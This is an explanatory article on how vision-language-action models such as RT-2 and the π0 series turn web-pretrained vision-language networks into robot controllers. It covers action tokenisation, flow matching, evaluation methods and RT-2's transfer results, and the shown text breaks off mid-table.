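# Transfer of web-scale language and vision knowledge to robot control

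## What could a robot learn from the internet, and how would we know?

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that controls a robot by turning camera images and an instruction in ordinary words into movement. Engineers build one by further training a network that has already learned from text and pictures on the internet, using recordings of robots at work. Google DeepMind introduced the name and the method in 2023 with a system called RT-2. Both quickly became industry standards, according to Lee (2026) in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*.

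The internet has an enormous amount of information about apples, cups and colours, but almost none about how far a particular robot arm should turn its wrist to pick up an apple. If what a network learns from web data also helps with physical tasks, robots will need much less training of their own. Experiments can show how much it helps, and with which parts of a task, though they take some care to set up.

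### How a robot learns a task

Someone might tell a robot arm at a kitchen counter, with a red apple, a red cup and a green cup in front of it, to move the apple to the cup of the same colour. RT-2's developers gave their robot almost exactly this instruction. To act on it, the arm needs a policy, which is a function that maps what a robot senses, and usually an instruction, to its next movements. Researchers write a policy as π(a | o, l), the probability of each possible action a given the observation o and the language instruction l. Each action is a small movement, such as shifting the gripper several centimetres, turning it slightly, or opening or closing it. Then the camera takes a new picture and the policy runs again. A task like this one can take dozens of rounds.

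Engineers could in principle write the policy by hand, but it is hard to specify detailed movements for every object and situation. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) gives this as the reason for learning from examples instead. These examples, called demonstrations, are recordings of a task done correctly. They can include the camera images, the robot's state and the commands it received at each moment. People usually record them by teleoperation, or steering the robot remotely. The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg compares the work to puppeteering in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025). It takes skill and patience, and an operator may have to fold the same towel over and over.

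Behaviour cloning means learning a policy by imitating demonstrations. For each recorded moment, the network receives the image o and the instruction l, and training makes the recorded action a more probable by minimising the average of −log π(a | o, l) over the dataset. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the method as simple and widely applicable, but lists covariate shift as one of its main weaknesses. The network learns only from situations that the operator's movements produced. When the robot acts by itself, a small error can move the gripper somewhere no operator ever took it. The camera then shows an unfamiliar view, and the next action is likely to be worse.

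Fresh camera images help the robot correct only some of its mistakes. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (LBM team, Toyota Research Institute, 2025) notes that hundreds to thousands of demonstrations can teach a complex behaviour, but policies trained on a single task remain brittle when the task or the surroundings change. Demonstrations are also specific to an embodiment, a particular robot body with its arms, grippers, joints and cameras. The commands that lift an apple with one arm may be useless for an arm with different joints.

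### Web data and robot data

A vision-language model (VLM) is a network that takes images and text as input and answers in text. It is trained mostly on images and text from the internet. Developers call this very large first round of training "pretraining" because further training can adapt the network to a narrower purpose. Given a photograph of the kitchen counter, a good VLM can answer that the apple is red and that the cup on the left is the same color, but its training never required it to move an apple.

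Web data is far more plentiful than robot data. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) drew mainly on a web collection of around 10 billion image-text pairs in 109 languages, filtered down to 1 billion training examples. Its robot data came from 13 robots over 17 months in an office kitchen. Lee puts the total at more than 130,000 teleoperated demonstrations, so there were over 7,000 filtered image-text pairs for every demonstration.

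Those units are hard to compare because one demonstration contains many images and commands. Goldberg converts both to time. A person would need on the order of 100,000 years to read and view the material used to train a present-day VLM, while the largest teleoperation dataset he knew of in August 2025 held about one year. Open datasets are even smaller. The largest open teleoperation dataset, according to *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (Allshire, Singh and colleagues, 2026), contains 3,553 hours across 195 tasks, or about five months of uninterrupted work. The team also had an internal collection of 7,000 hours.

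The number of hours recorded can be a misleading measure of robot data, though, because it doesn't reflect variety. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, gathered 22 years of robot data in four years, but only from machines that sort parcels. A general-purpose robot needs data from varied tasks, objects and surroundings, and variety is a large part of the web's appeal. Brohan and colleagues thought robot data was unlikely to match the web's scale soon, so they wanted to reuse a vision-language model instead of starting from scratch.

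### Recognition, reasoning and movement

Transfer means that training on one kind of data improves performance on another. In the apple task, it could help with recognition, reasoning or movement. Recognition links words to things in the picture, such as the apple, the cups and their colours. Reasoning works out that the red cup is the target because the apple is red. Movement involves gripping the smooth, round fruit firmly enough to lift it, then letting go in the right place without tipping the cup over.

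Success at this task is good evidence about recognition and reasoning but rather weak evidence about movement. Moving one object near another was one of seven skills in RT-2's demonstrations, so the training data already covered that kind of motion, with plainer instructions. Brohan and colleagues expected concepts to transfer from the web, including nouns and relations missing from the robot data, but did not expect the web to supply new motions.

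People retelling these results can easily lose the distinction between what came from the web and what came from robot data. Karol Hausman, who worked on RT-2, recalled in an interview quoted by Lee how a robot moved a Coke can to a photograph of Taylor Swift, who appeared nowhere in the robot data. He credited internet data with connecting the name to the picture and the picture to the right motion. The name and the face did come from the web, but human operators had demonstrated that kind of motion many times.

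Researchers have long had reason to expect movement to be the difficult part. In *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec (1988) observed that computers can fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that giving them a one-year-old's skills of perception and mobility is difficult or impossible. This observation is known as Moravec's paradox. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes early examples. In the early 1970s, laboratories at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and arms to their reasoning programs. The programs could reason about as well as college freshmen, but the best robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. By 1991, Carnegie Mellon had computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but the robots available to move the pieces were unreliable.

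Moravec attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the human brain are efficiently organised for it. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it. They overlook how hard moving is because everyone can do it. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) argues that the pattern still holds, since the most capable robot in a typical household is a vacuum cleaner, while AI systems pass medical licensing exams and write software.

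Moravec considered both perception and action hard for computers, but VLMs have since learned much of visual recognition from web pictures and their captions. No comparable record exists of what fingers do. Hardly anyone could write down the forces they used to pick up an apple, though people can write down how they solved an equation. Moravec's paradox may therefore be due as much to missing data as to the difficulty of movement itself. If so, more physical data should reduce it, whereas more web text and images would help only with the parts of a task that people have written about or photographed.

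### What counts as evidence of transfer

A robot that puts the apple by the red cup may have learned to do so from the demonstrations alone, without any help from the web. The basic test compares two policies with the same network design and the same robot data, one starting from web-pretrained weights and the other from random weights. Any reliable difference between them is then due to pretraining.

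Brohan and colleagues ran this comparison with a network of 5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). They also compared RT-2 with its predecessor RT-1, which had learned from the same robot data without a VLM. RT-2 generalised much better than both RT-1 and the network trained from scratch. Neither comparison is perfect, but together they are more convincing than either alone. RT-1 differed from RT-2 in design and size (it had only 35 million parameters) as well as in pretraining. The network trained from scratch was the same size as RT-2, but a network that large may do badly because 130,000 demonstrations are too few to train it.

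Transfer can also let a robot learn a new task from less data. The Toyota team pretrained policies on about 1,700 hours of robot demonstrations and then taught them new tasks. In setting a breakfast table, a pretrained policy given 15% of the task's demonstrations beat a policy trained from scratch on all of them. The pretraining data came from robots, so the experiment doesn't test transfer from the web, but it is a good model of how to do so. The evaluators did not know which policy was running, and the order was random. They used camera overlays to put objects back in the same starting positions, and ran 50 real-world trials per task for each policy. Even so, the team found an error in its pretraining after finishing the evaluations.

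The choice of test matters as much as the choice of comparison. On tasks that the demonstrations covered, RT-1 did about as well as RT-2, so transfer has to be looked for in things absent from the robot data. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, sort such tests by what changes:

- A visual change alters the picture, as a new tablecloth would.
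- A semantic change alters the instruction, for example from "the red cup" to "the cup of the same colour".
- A behavioural change is one where an expert would have to move differently, as with a heavier apple.

One test can combine several of these. Knowledge found on the internet, such as the usual colour of a tennis ball, is a separate category within the semantic changes.

It can be hard to establish that something was absent from a model's training data. One of the two vision-language models behind RT-2 was pretrained partly on planning exercises that included robot images. These exercises contained no movement commands, but Brohan and colleagues acknowledge that they could resemble the test scenes.

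Tests also need to rule out luck. If a robot is asked for one of two cups by colour, a policy that ignores colour will still pick the right one half the time. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), a benchmark of everyday reasoning for robots, therefore adds a baseline to a memory test that lifts one of two mugs at random. Another of its tests requires the robot to pick up an object by a particular part. When the researchers accepted a grip on any part, success roughly doubled, so about half of the successful lifts had used the wrong part. They interpret this as a failure of reasoning, which is plausible, but some parts are also physically harder to grip than others.

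Researchers most often report the success rate, the share of trials that a robot completes in full, but this doesn't show where a policy went wrong. A robot that carries the apple to the green cup and a robot that never moves both score zero. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) tested a policy that had to flip a pancake and serve it. It succeeded in 4 of 23 trials, or 17%, yet it flipped the pancake every time and usually failed at picking it up afterwards. Task progress, the average share of a task's steps completed, counts such partial success. It can differ widely from the success rate. When Allshire and colleagues had robots turn mugs the right way up, their best policy completed 2% of trials and made 35% progress. A list of the completed steps is even more useful for questions about transfer, since it can distinguish a robot that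 chose the wrong cup from one that dropped the apple.

Small numbers of trials also make results uncertain. Robot tests are slow, and *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers often run only 10 to 60 trials. For a success rate p measured over n trials, the 95% confidence interval is roughly p ± 1.96√(p(1−p)/n). Near 50% success, that is about 30 percentage points either way with 10 trials and 10 points with 100 (*RoboLab*, 2026). Telling a true rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 356 trials per policy, according to *Physical AI* (2026). About two dozen should usually be enough to detect a jump from 20% to 60%. RT-2's tests of web knowledge used 38 instructions with five trials each. Five trials are far too few to judge the apple instruction by itself, but the success rate pooled over all 190 is accurate to within about 7 points if the trials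 are independent.

The formula accounts only for chance, but the room also affects results. Kress-Gazit and colleagues' shirt-folding policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After someone reorganised the laboratory, they ran it again from the same starting positions, and it failed all 8 trials. Results from different laboratories are even harder to compare. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, Abuelsamen (2026) reviewed 113 papers on robots with multi-fingered hands and found that only 70 reported the number of trials behind a success rate. Of the 98 that defined success, no two used the same definition.

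## How does a model trained on text and images come to output movements?

A vision-language model outputs words, but a robot arm needs numbers, often dozens of times a second. Engineers can write movements as a kind of text that the existing network can produce, or they can attach a smaller network that outputs the numbers directly. Several recent systems do both. The choice affects how fast and how precisely a robot moves, and how knowledge from the web can influence its movements.

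### Writing movements as text

Language models process text as tokens, short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a number. The network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, adds a likely one to the text, and repeats. RT-2 produces movements in the same way. Brohan and colleagues represented each action as eight whole numbers and trained the network to output those numbers.

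The first number is a flag for continuing or ending the attempt, according to DeepMind's announcement of the model. The next three numbers give the change in the gripper's position, three more give its rotation, and the last gives its extension. All but the flag vary continuously, so the developers divided the range of each into 256 equal bins.

One of the paper's examples, in which a hungry user gets a chocolate bar, contains the string "1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255". If positions ranged over plus or minus 10 cm, each of the 256 position bins would be 200/256, or about 0.78 mm, wide. The middle of bin 136 would then be at −100 + 136.5 × 200/256, or about 6.6 mm.

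| Number | Quantity | Meaning under the assumed ranges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Continue or end | Probably "continue" |
| 128 | Position, x | +0.4 mm |
| 124 | Position, y | −2.7 mm |
| 136 | Position, z | +6.6 mm (upward) |
| 121 | Rotation about x | −1.5° |
| 158 | Rotation about y | +7.1° |
| 111 | Rotation about z | −3.9° |
| 255 | Gripper extension | Top of the range |

A flag of 1 probably means "continue", since every string that Brohan and colleagues show for a robot with work left to do starts with 1. The arm rises by less than a centimetre and tilts a little, and then the network receives a new picture. Rounding to the middle of a bin shifts the position by at most 0.4 mm in each direction. That hardly matters when picking up a chocolate bar, but it could when inserting a tight-fitting plug.

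The network learns what these numbers mean from the robot data. Each recorded moment becomes an image with a question about what the robot should do to carry out the instruction, and the recorded string is the correct answer. One of RT-2's two underlying models, PaLI-X, already had a token for each whole number up to 1000. The other, PaLM-E, did not, so the developers reassigned its 256 least used tokens to the bins. During robot tasks, the software allows only valid action tokens, so the network cannot answer with a sentence.

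The training objective is still behaviour cloning. If an action a consists of the tokens a₁ to a₈, its probability is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens, and the loss (the quantity that training minimises) becomes a sum:

−log π(a | o, l) = −Σ log p(aᵢ | a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁, o, l)

RT-2 learns to output movements using the same loss that trains a language model to predict the next word, so it needed no new parameters. The weights trained to describe pictures also produce the movements, which is a large part of why its developers hoped that web knowledge would carry over to robot control.

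### Mixing web data and robot data

Further training on robot data alone can damage what a network learned earlier. RT-2's developers therefore used co-training, which they call co-fine-tuning. The project page *RT2* describes this as keeping some of the old vision and text data while adding robot data.

Each training step draws a batch that mixes web examples with robot examples. For a web photograph, the correct answer might be a caption. For a picture from the robot's camera, it is a string of action tokens. The network predicts an answer to each example, and a single update to its weights reduces the error on the whole batch. Since there is far more web data, Brohan and colleagues sampled robot examples at a higher rate than their share of the data.

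The proportions and contents of the mixture vary between systems. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026), from the electronics company Xiaomi, used one vision-language example for every six robot examples. Some of the vision-language examples were questions about pictures from robots' cameras, including wrist cameras, which show things from angles rare in ordinary photographs. *π0.5* (2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, combined web captions, questions and object locations with recordings from many robots, including about 400 hours of mobile robots doing housework in about 100 homes.

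A co-trained policy can benefit from web data both through its initial weights and through the web data it continues to train on. An experiment that removes only the web data used in co-training therefore underestimates the web's total contribution.

### Action chunks and compressed tokens

RT-2 predicts one action per picture. Its 55-billion-parameter version ran on a cloud service at 1 to 3 actions a second, and its 5-billion-parameter version reached about 5. These rates are enough to push a can across a table, but more dexterous work needs more frequent commands. In *π0*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) sent some of their robots 50 commands a second to fold laundry.

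A policy can reach such rates by predicting an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements, in one step. Chunks also make movements more consistent and reduce the build-up of small errors, since the policy makes fewer separate decisions. However, the robot carries out part of each chunk without using new pictures.

Writing a chunk in bins takes many tokens. At one token per number, a two-armed robot that needs 14 numbers per command and 50 commands per second uses 700 tokens for one second of movement. Neighbouring commands are also nearly identical, so a network can reach a low loss by copying the previous command, without learning much about the task.

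Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025) isolated this problem with a toy experiment in *FAST*. They trained a small network to draw a smooth curve through four given points, using the usual 256 bins. They kept the curves the same but increased the samples per curve from 25 to 800. The error rose steeply, and eventually the network just repeated its first value. The task had not become more complex, so the rise in error came from how the curves were encoded.

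Their solution, FAST, compresses a chunk before the network has to predict it:

1. Rescale each dimension of the action so that most values lie between −1 and 1.
2. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a sequence of H values as a sum of waves. Up to a scaling factor, the weight of wave k is Σ aₜ cos(πk(t + ½)/H), where t runs from 0 to H − 1. Slow waves describe the overall shape of the movement and fast waves describe sudden changes.
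3. Multiply the weights by a constant and round them to whole numbers. Robot movements are mostly smooth, so most of the fast waves get a weight of zero.
4. List the slow waves first, then use byte-pair encoding, a method that also compresses text for language models, to merge frequent combinations of numbers into single tokens.

The JPEG image format uses the same transform for the same reason. Every step except the rounding is reversible, so software can turn the predicted tokens back into movements. One second of shirt folding shrinks from 700 tokens to 53. At 5 commands a second, the reduction is much smaller, from 35 tokens to 20. Across the datasets, FAST needed roughly 30 tokens per arm per second regardless of the command rate, which suggests that it captures the complexity of the movement.

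On real robots, policies that encoded movements with ordinary bins made no progress on clearing a table at 20 commands a second or folding shirts at 50. Policies that used FAST learned both tasks. Switching to FAST also greatly improved shirt folding with OpenVLA, a model with a different backbone (the large pretrained network inside a vision-language-action model). An early model's poor result on a dexterous task may therefore reflect how its developers encoded movements, and is weak evidence about the knowledge in its backbone.

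Other researchers let a network learn the compression. *ActionPiece* (2026) reviews several such methods and proposes one designed to keep physically similar movements close together in the code. With plain bins, by contrast, the loss is the same whether a prediction misses by one bin or by a hundred. In Pertsch and colleagues' tests, a learned code did about as well as FAST on some tasks and worse on others, particularly dexterous ones.

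With FAST, the model still generates tokens one at a time, and each token requires a pass through the backbone. A one-second chunk took about 750 milliseconds to compute on a desktop graphics card. A robot that waited for each chunk and then executed all of it would stand still over 40% of the time.

### When two movements are both right

The network would be faster if it output all the numbers at once, without tokens. The simplest way to train it is regression, which minimises the average of ‖π(o, l) − a‖², the squared distance between the predicted action π(o, l) and the recorded action a. This can fail when the same situation allows several good movements.

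Suppose a cup stands between the gripper and an apple. Half of the operators pass the cup 5 cm to the left, and half pass it 5 cm to the right. If the network always predicts "5 cm left", its squared error is 0 in half of the cases and 100 in the other half, or 50 on average. If it predicts the middle, the error is always 25. Training therefore favours the middle, and the gripper hits the cup. In general, the prediction that minimises squared error is the average of the recorded actions, even if no operator performed that average action.

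Tokens avoid this because the network can give a high probability to one bin on the left and another on the right, and almost none to the bins between them. *Diffusion Policy* (2023) popularised another solution for robots, in which the network starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a movement. Black and colleagues used a closely related method called flow matching.

Training with flow matching begins with a recorded action chunk A and random noise e of the same size. For a randomly chosen t between 0 and 1, the software mixes them:

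xₜ = tA + (1 − t)e

The mixture xₜ is pure noise e at t = 0 and the recorded movement A at t = 1. In between, it moves in a straight line at a constant velocity of A − e. The network receives the mixture, t, the images o and the instruction l, and learns to predict this velocity by minimising ‖v(xₜ, t, o, l) − (A − e)‖², where v is its prediction.

When the robot is working, there is no recorded movement to start from. The software draws fresh noise and follows the predicted velocity in small steps of size δ:

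xₜ₊δ = xₜ + δ · v(xₜ, t, o, l)

Black and colleagues used ten steps, so δ was 0.1. For a single number, suppose the noise is −1 and the recorded action is 5. At t = 0.4 the mixture is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (−1) = 1.4, and the velocity is 6. Following it for the remaining 0.6 units of time leads to 1.4 + 3.6 = 5, as it should. (Black and colleagues print the target as e − A, but with their own stepping rule this would lead away from the movement. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, give it as A − e.)

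Although this loss is also a squared error, the result isn't an average. *MARS Policy* (2026) attributes the difference to the random starting point. In the example with the cup, the predicted velocity at first points roughly towards the middle. But a mixture that lies slightly to the right is more likely to have come from a movement to the right. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 cm, a point half a centimetre right of centre at t = 0.3 is about 21 times as likely to belong to a rightward movement as to a leftward one. The predicted velocity then points to the right, and the small initial difference grows into a movement to that side.

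It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Pan and colleagues compared flow matching with regression on 28 common benchmarks, using the same network designs for both. They performed about equally well on most tasks, and flow matching was clearly better only on a few that needed high precision. The team also tested carrying out the average of 64 movements from a flow policy. On a tool-hanging task, this lowered success only from 80% to 76%. If the movements had been very different, success should have fallen much further. The team attributes the advantage of flow matching mainly to refining a movement in several steps, with some noise during training. Their simplified policy, which uses only two steps, did about as well as flow matching.

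Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* that standard simulation benchmarks rarely contain several distinct movements for the same situation, and that regression remains competitive there. General-purpose robots are trained on more varied data, which comes from many operators and earlier policies. Ai, Amin and colleagues warn in *π0.7* that naive training on such mixed data averages different strategies into a poor one. The averaging in the cup example is therefore a real risk, but avoiding it is probably not the main reason flow matching works well.

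### The action expert

Flow matching requires several passes through a network for each chunk of movements, which would be slow if the network had billions of parameters. Black and colleagues therefore attached a smaller network, the action expert, to the backbone to produce the continuous movements. The backbone was PaliGemma, an open vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, and the action expert had 300 million.

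The backbone processes the images and instructions, while the expert processes the robot's joint positions and the noisy action chunk. The two exchange information through attention, which lets a network combine information from different parts of its input. The software stores the backbone's results for the expert to reuse, so the backbone processes the images only once per chunk. With three cameras, encoding the images took 14 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card, the rest of the backbone's work took 32, and all ten passes through the expert together took 27. The total of 73 milliseconds is about a tenth of the time the same model needed with FAST tokens.

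The action expert starts from random weights, so it learns all its movements from robot data and gets web knowledge only through the backbone. In the apple task, the backbone may represent which cup is red, but the expert must learn to use that information.

FAST tokens are slow to produce but quick to learn from. By training on them, Pertsch and colleagues matched the original π0 with a fifth of the computing time. π0.5 therefore uses FAST tokens in training, but on the robot only an action expert, trained by flow matching, produces movements. The backbone was first trained for 280,000 steps to predict FAST tokens alongside ordinary text. The action expert was then added, and both were trained for another 80,000 steps to minimise the token loss plus ten times the flow-matching loss. π*0.6 (2025), a later model from the same company, combined the two losses from the start while blocking the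 expert's training signal from changing the backbone.

### Choosing the next subtask

An instruction such as "clean the bedroom" describes several minutes of work, but an action chunk covers only about a second. Many systems therefore have one part that writes the next subtask in words, such as "pick up the pillow", and another part that carries it out.

Earlier systems often used a separate vision-language model to write the subtasks. π0.5 does both jobs with one network. If s is the subtask, its developers write the probability of the whole output as

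π(a, s | o, l) = π(s | o, l) · π(a | o, s)

The first step is to choose a subtask from the images and the overall instruction. The second is to choose movements from the images and the subtask, without the overall instruction. The first step runs less often because a subtask usually lasts for many chunks of movements.

To teach the first step, annotators divided recordings of long tasks into segments and described each one. Experts also steered a working robot with words, choosing one subtask after another while the trained policy carried them out. Recordings of these sessions demonstrate good decisions without requiring new demonstrations of movement.

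In a simple version of this, one RT-2 variant was trained for a few hundred extra steps and wrote a short plan before each action. In the example that produced the string decoded above, the instruction was only "I'm hungry", and the plan was to pick up the chocolate bar. *Actions as Language* (2025) goes further by having the model write everything as ordinary text: first the subtask, then a description of the motion, and finally the numbers for each joint or direction.

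Splitting robot control into two levels makes web knowledge easier to use. Training on text prepares the higher level for problems such as inferring that a hungry person might want a chocolate bar. It can then produce a plain instruction that resembles the robot's training data, though the lower level must still be able to carry it out.

### A current design and its speed

π0.7, from 2026, combines most of these methods. Its backbone is a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, and its action expert has 860 million. It takes pictures from up to four cameras, including some from the past few seconds, together with the robot's joint positions. The expert turns noise into a chunk of 50 actions in five steps. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 of these before switching to a new chunk, and a simple controller moves the motors towards each target.

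The instructions are more detailed than in earlier models. A separate policy with the same architecture writes the subtask. An image generator with 14 billion parameters can also draw what the cameras should show a few seconds later. A picture can show how to grip the handle, which the instruction "Open the fridge door" doesn't specify. Each set of pictures takes 1.25 seconds to generate on four data-centre chips, so the system requests a new set only when the subtask changes or four seconds have passed. The robot keeps moving in the meantime.

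Ai and colleagues also label each training recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. This lets them train on clumsy and failed attempts without teaching the robot to imitate them. When the robot is working, they always request a quality of 5, no mistakes and a fast pace. The labels also reduce the averaging problem, because slow and fast ways of doing a task no longer appear as different outputs for the same input.

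| Model | Parameters | Time to compute one prediction | Commands per second | Predictions per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-2, large | 55 billion | about 0.3 to 1 s | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| RT-2, small | 5 billion | about 0.2 s | about 5 | about 5 |
| π0 | 3.3 billion | 0.073 s | 50 | 2 |
| π0.7 | about 5 billion | 0.038 to 0.127 s | 50 | 2 to 3.3 |

The last two rows are for robots that accept 50 commands a second, though some arms accept only 20. The computing times are for different hardware, so they do not show how much of the improvement is due to better design.

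A higher command rate does not necessarily make a robot react faster. π0 issues at least ten times as many commands per second as the small RT-2, but it uses new pictures less often, only twice a second. If someone moves the apple just after the cameras take their pictures, the arm may continue towards the old position for half a second or more. The benefit of the high command rate is that movements are smooth and precise.

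Computing the next chunk also takes time, during which the robot must either wait or act on old information. Xiaomi's model needs 80 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card. Meanwhile, the robot continues with the current chunk, and the network receives the actions already under way so that the next chunk follows smoothly from them. This brought back the problem of copying, because the network could predict later actions from the ones it had just received and make little use of the camera images. Xiaomi therefore blocked the later part of each new chunk from using the earlier actions directly, so that it has to depend on the images and the instruction.

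## What did RT-2 carry over from the web, and what did it not?

In 2023 Brohan and colleagues ran about 6,000 trials to measure what RT-2 had gained from web data. RT-2 did no better than its predecessor, RT-1, on tasks that the robot demonstrations covered, but it succeeded about twice as often with unfamiliar objects and surroundings. The best version succeeded more than three times as often as RT-1 on instructions that required knowledge missing from the robot data. RT-2 gained no new physical skills from the web.

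### The policies in the comparison

The team tested two main versions of RT-2. The larger has 55 billion parameters and uses PaLI-X as its backbone, while the smaller has 12 billion and uses PaLM-E. Robot data made up about half of the training mixture for the larger version and two thirds for the smaller. The baselines were four other policies trained on the same robot data.

The most important baseline is RT-1, which Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2022) designed to be small and fast. It has 35 million parameters, takes the last six camera images and an instruction as input, and issues three commands a second. In their own tests, it carried out 97% of the instructions it had trained on and 76% of 21 new ones that combined familiar verbs and objects in new ways.

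RT-1 contains no VLM, but parts of it are pretrained. Its image-processing part had already learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and a separate pretrained network converts the instruction into numbers. Starting the image-processing part from random weights instead reduced success on the 21 new instructions from 76% to 43%. Comparing RT-2 with RT-1 therefore shows what a VLM adds to a modest amount of pretraining, but not what RT-1 had already gained from ordinary photographs.

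MOO, another baseline, keeps the web knowledge in a separate module. *Open-World Object Manipulation using Pre-Trained Vision-Language Models* (Stone, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) combined a policy like RT-1 with an object detector trained on web data. For the instruction "pick stuffed toy whale", the detector finds the whale in the first camera image, and the software marks its centre with a single pixel in an extra image layer. The policy receives the marked image and the verb "pick", but not the name of the object, so it only has to learn to grasp whatever is at the marked spot.

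The last two baselines, R3M and VC-1, use an RT-1 network with image encoders that other researchers had pretrained for robotics. R3M's encoder learned from first-person videos of people's everyday activities.

### Familiar tasks and unfamiliar conditions

The first test used more than 200 instructions from the training data, such as knocking over a can or opening a drawer, with the objects in new positions. RT-1 succeeded in 92% of trials, and the two versions of RT-2 in 91% and 93%. RT-1 left little room for improvement, so this is weak evidence about whether web data can help with familiar movements. But it shows that a network trained mostly to describe pictures can learn to control an arm as reliably as one designed for robot control.

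The second test covered more than 280 tasks in which something was unfamiliar. New objects ranged from a banana to an egg separator, which is harder to grasp. The new environments were a kitchen sink and, as the harder case, an office desk with monitors.| Condition | RT-1 | MOO | R3M | VC-1 | RT-2 (PaLI-X) | RT-2 (PaLM-E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 92% | 75% | 45% | 63% | 91% | 93% |
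| New objects, easier | 31% | 58% | 32% | 34% | 70% | 84% |
| New objects, harder | 43% | 48% | 14% | 10% | 62% | 76% |
| New backgrounds, easier | 71% | 38% | 13% | 13% | 96% | 75% |
| New backgrounds, harder | 9% | 41% | 9% | 3% | 48% | 71% |
| New environments, easier | 26% | 19% | 0% | 0% | 63% | 36% |
| New environments, harder | 14% | 3% | 2% | 0% | 35% | 33% |
| Average in new conditions | 32% | 35% | 12% | 10% | 62% | 62% |

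Most of these instructions are to pick something up or move it near something else, actions the demonstrations cover. The improvement from 32% to 62% therefore probably comes mostly from recognising things better. The difference is especially large where both the object and the background are new. RT-1 succeeded in 9% of those trials, and the two versions of RT-2 in 48% and 71%.

PaLM-E's pretraining included robot images that may resemble the test scenes. However, the PaLI-X version of RT-2 reached the same average, and Brohan and colleagues mention no such overlap for it, so these images are unlikely to be the main reason for RT-2's success.

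MOO did better than RT-1 with new objects and hard backgrounds, where finding the object is a large part of the problem, but worse on familiar tasks and in new environments. RT-2 beat MOO in every row. This suggests that web knowledge is more useful inside the policy than in a separate detector, but the policies also differ greatly in size. The main version of MOO has 111 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as the smaller version of RT-2. When Stone and colleagues cut MOO to 10 million parameters, its success rate with unseen objects fell from 79% to 50%, so size alone can make a large difference.

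Policies that used R3M and VC-1, two visual encoders pretrained on pictures or video, did much worse than RT-1, even on familiar tasks. Such pretraining evidently doesn't help every policy, and it matters how engineers connect the encoder to the rest of the network.

### Instructions that required web knowledge

For the third test, the team wrote 38 instructions involving things absent from the robot data, such as logos and photographs of celebrities. They ran each instruction five times with RT-1, VC-1 and both versions of RT-2, testing the four policies one after another in the same conditions.

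| Group | Example | RT-1 | RT-2 (PaLM-E) | RT-2 (PaLI-X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols: letters and digits | "move coke can near 3" | 27% | 67% | 93% |
| Symbols: matching pictures | "move apple to tree" | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Symbols: animals and shapes | "push coke can on top of heart" | 0% | 20% | 93% |
| Reasoning: arithmetic | "move banana near the answer of three times two" | 5% | 35% | 25% |
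| Reasoning: logos | "move cup to a search engine" | 0% | 56% | 52% |
| Reasoning: nutrition | "get me a healthy snack" | 32% | 44% | 48% |
| Reasoning: colours and languages | "mueve la manzana al vaso verde" | 28% | 35% | 58% |
| People: celebrities | "move coke can to tom cruise" | 20% | 33% | 53% |
| People: descriptions | "move coke can to person with glasses" | 20% | 53% | 53% |

The PaLI-X version of RT-2 had an average success rate of 82% on symbols, 46% on reasoning and 53% on people. With the three categories weighted equally, its overall average was 60%, compared with 40% for the PaLM-E version, 17% for RT-1 and 11% for VC-1. Across individual trials, the PaLI-X version succeeded in 109 of 190 (57%) and RT-1 in 34 (18%), a gap too large to plausibly be due to chance.

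On the overall average, RT-2's improvement was more than threefold, which Yevgen Chebotar and Tianhe Yu describe in DeepMind's announcement as an improvement "across all categories". The best version's improvement was about fivefold for symbols but slightly under threefold for reasoning and people.

RT-1 had no way to learn what Tom Cruise looks like, so its three successes in 15 celebrity trials were presumably luck. Some of RT-2's successes may also have been luck, since there were only a few places to put the can.

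The best version of RT-2 succeeded in 58% of trials in the colours and languages group, which includes the instruction to move the apple to the cup of the same colour. It succeeded in 91% of trials on familiar tasks, which required similar movements. Many of its failures in the colours and languages group therefore probably came from misunderstanding which object or place the instruction meant. The published results don't separate these from cases where the robot chose correctly and then dropped the object.

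Both versions of RT-2 learned from the same robot data, but one scored 82% on symbol tasks and the other 36%. What a robot gains from the web seems to depend heavily on the VLM and how engineers train it further. Brohan and colleagues attribute the PaLM-E version's better arithmetic to its pretraining data. They may be right, but it succeeded in 7 of 20 trials, compared with 5 of 20 for the other version.

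This test did not include MOO, although MOO had the highest average of the four baselines in unfamiliar conditions. MOO might have done well on some of the symbols, because a detector that can recognise a dog or a star could mark it for the policy. It would probably have done poorly on reasoning, because it depends on instructions that name or describe the object directly.

### How much came from pretraining?

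The team also trained the PaLI-X version in three ways. They trained one network from random weights, fine-tuned others from pretrained weights using only robot data, and co-trained the rest on robot and web data together. They compared these networks only in the unfamiliar conditions. In the table, the first number in each pair is for the easier cases and the second is for the harder ones.

| Parameters | Training | New objects | New backgrounds | New environments | Average |
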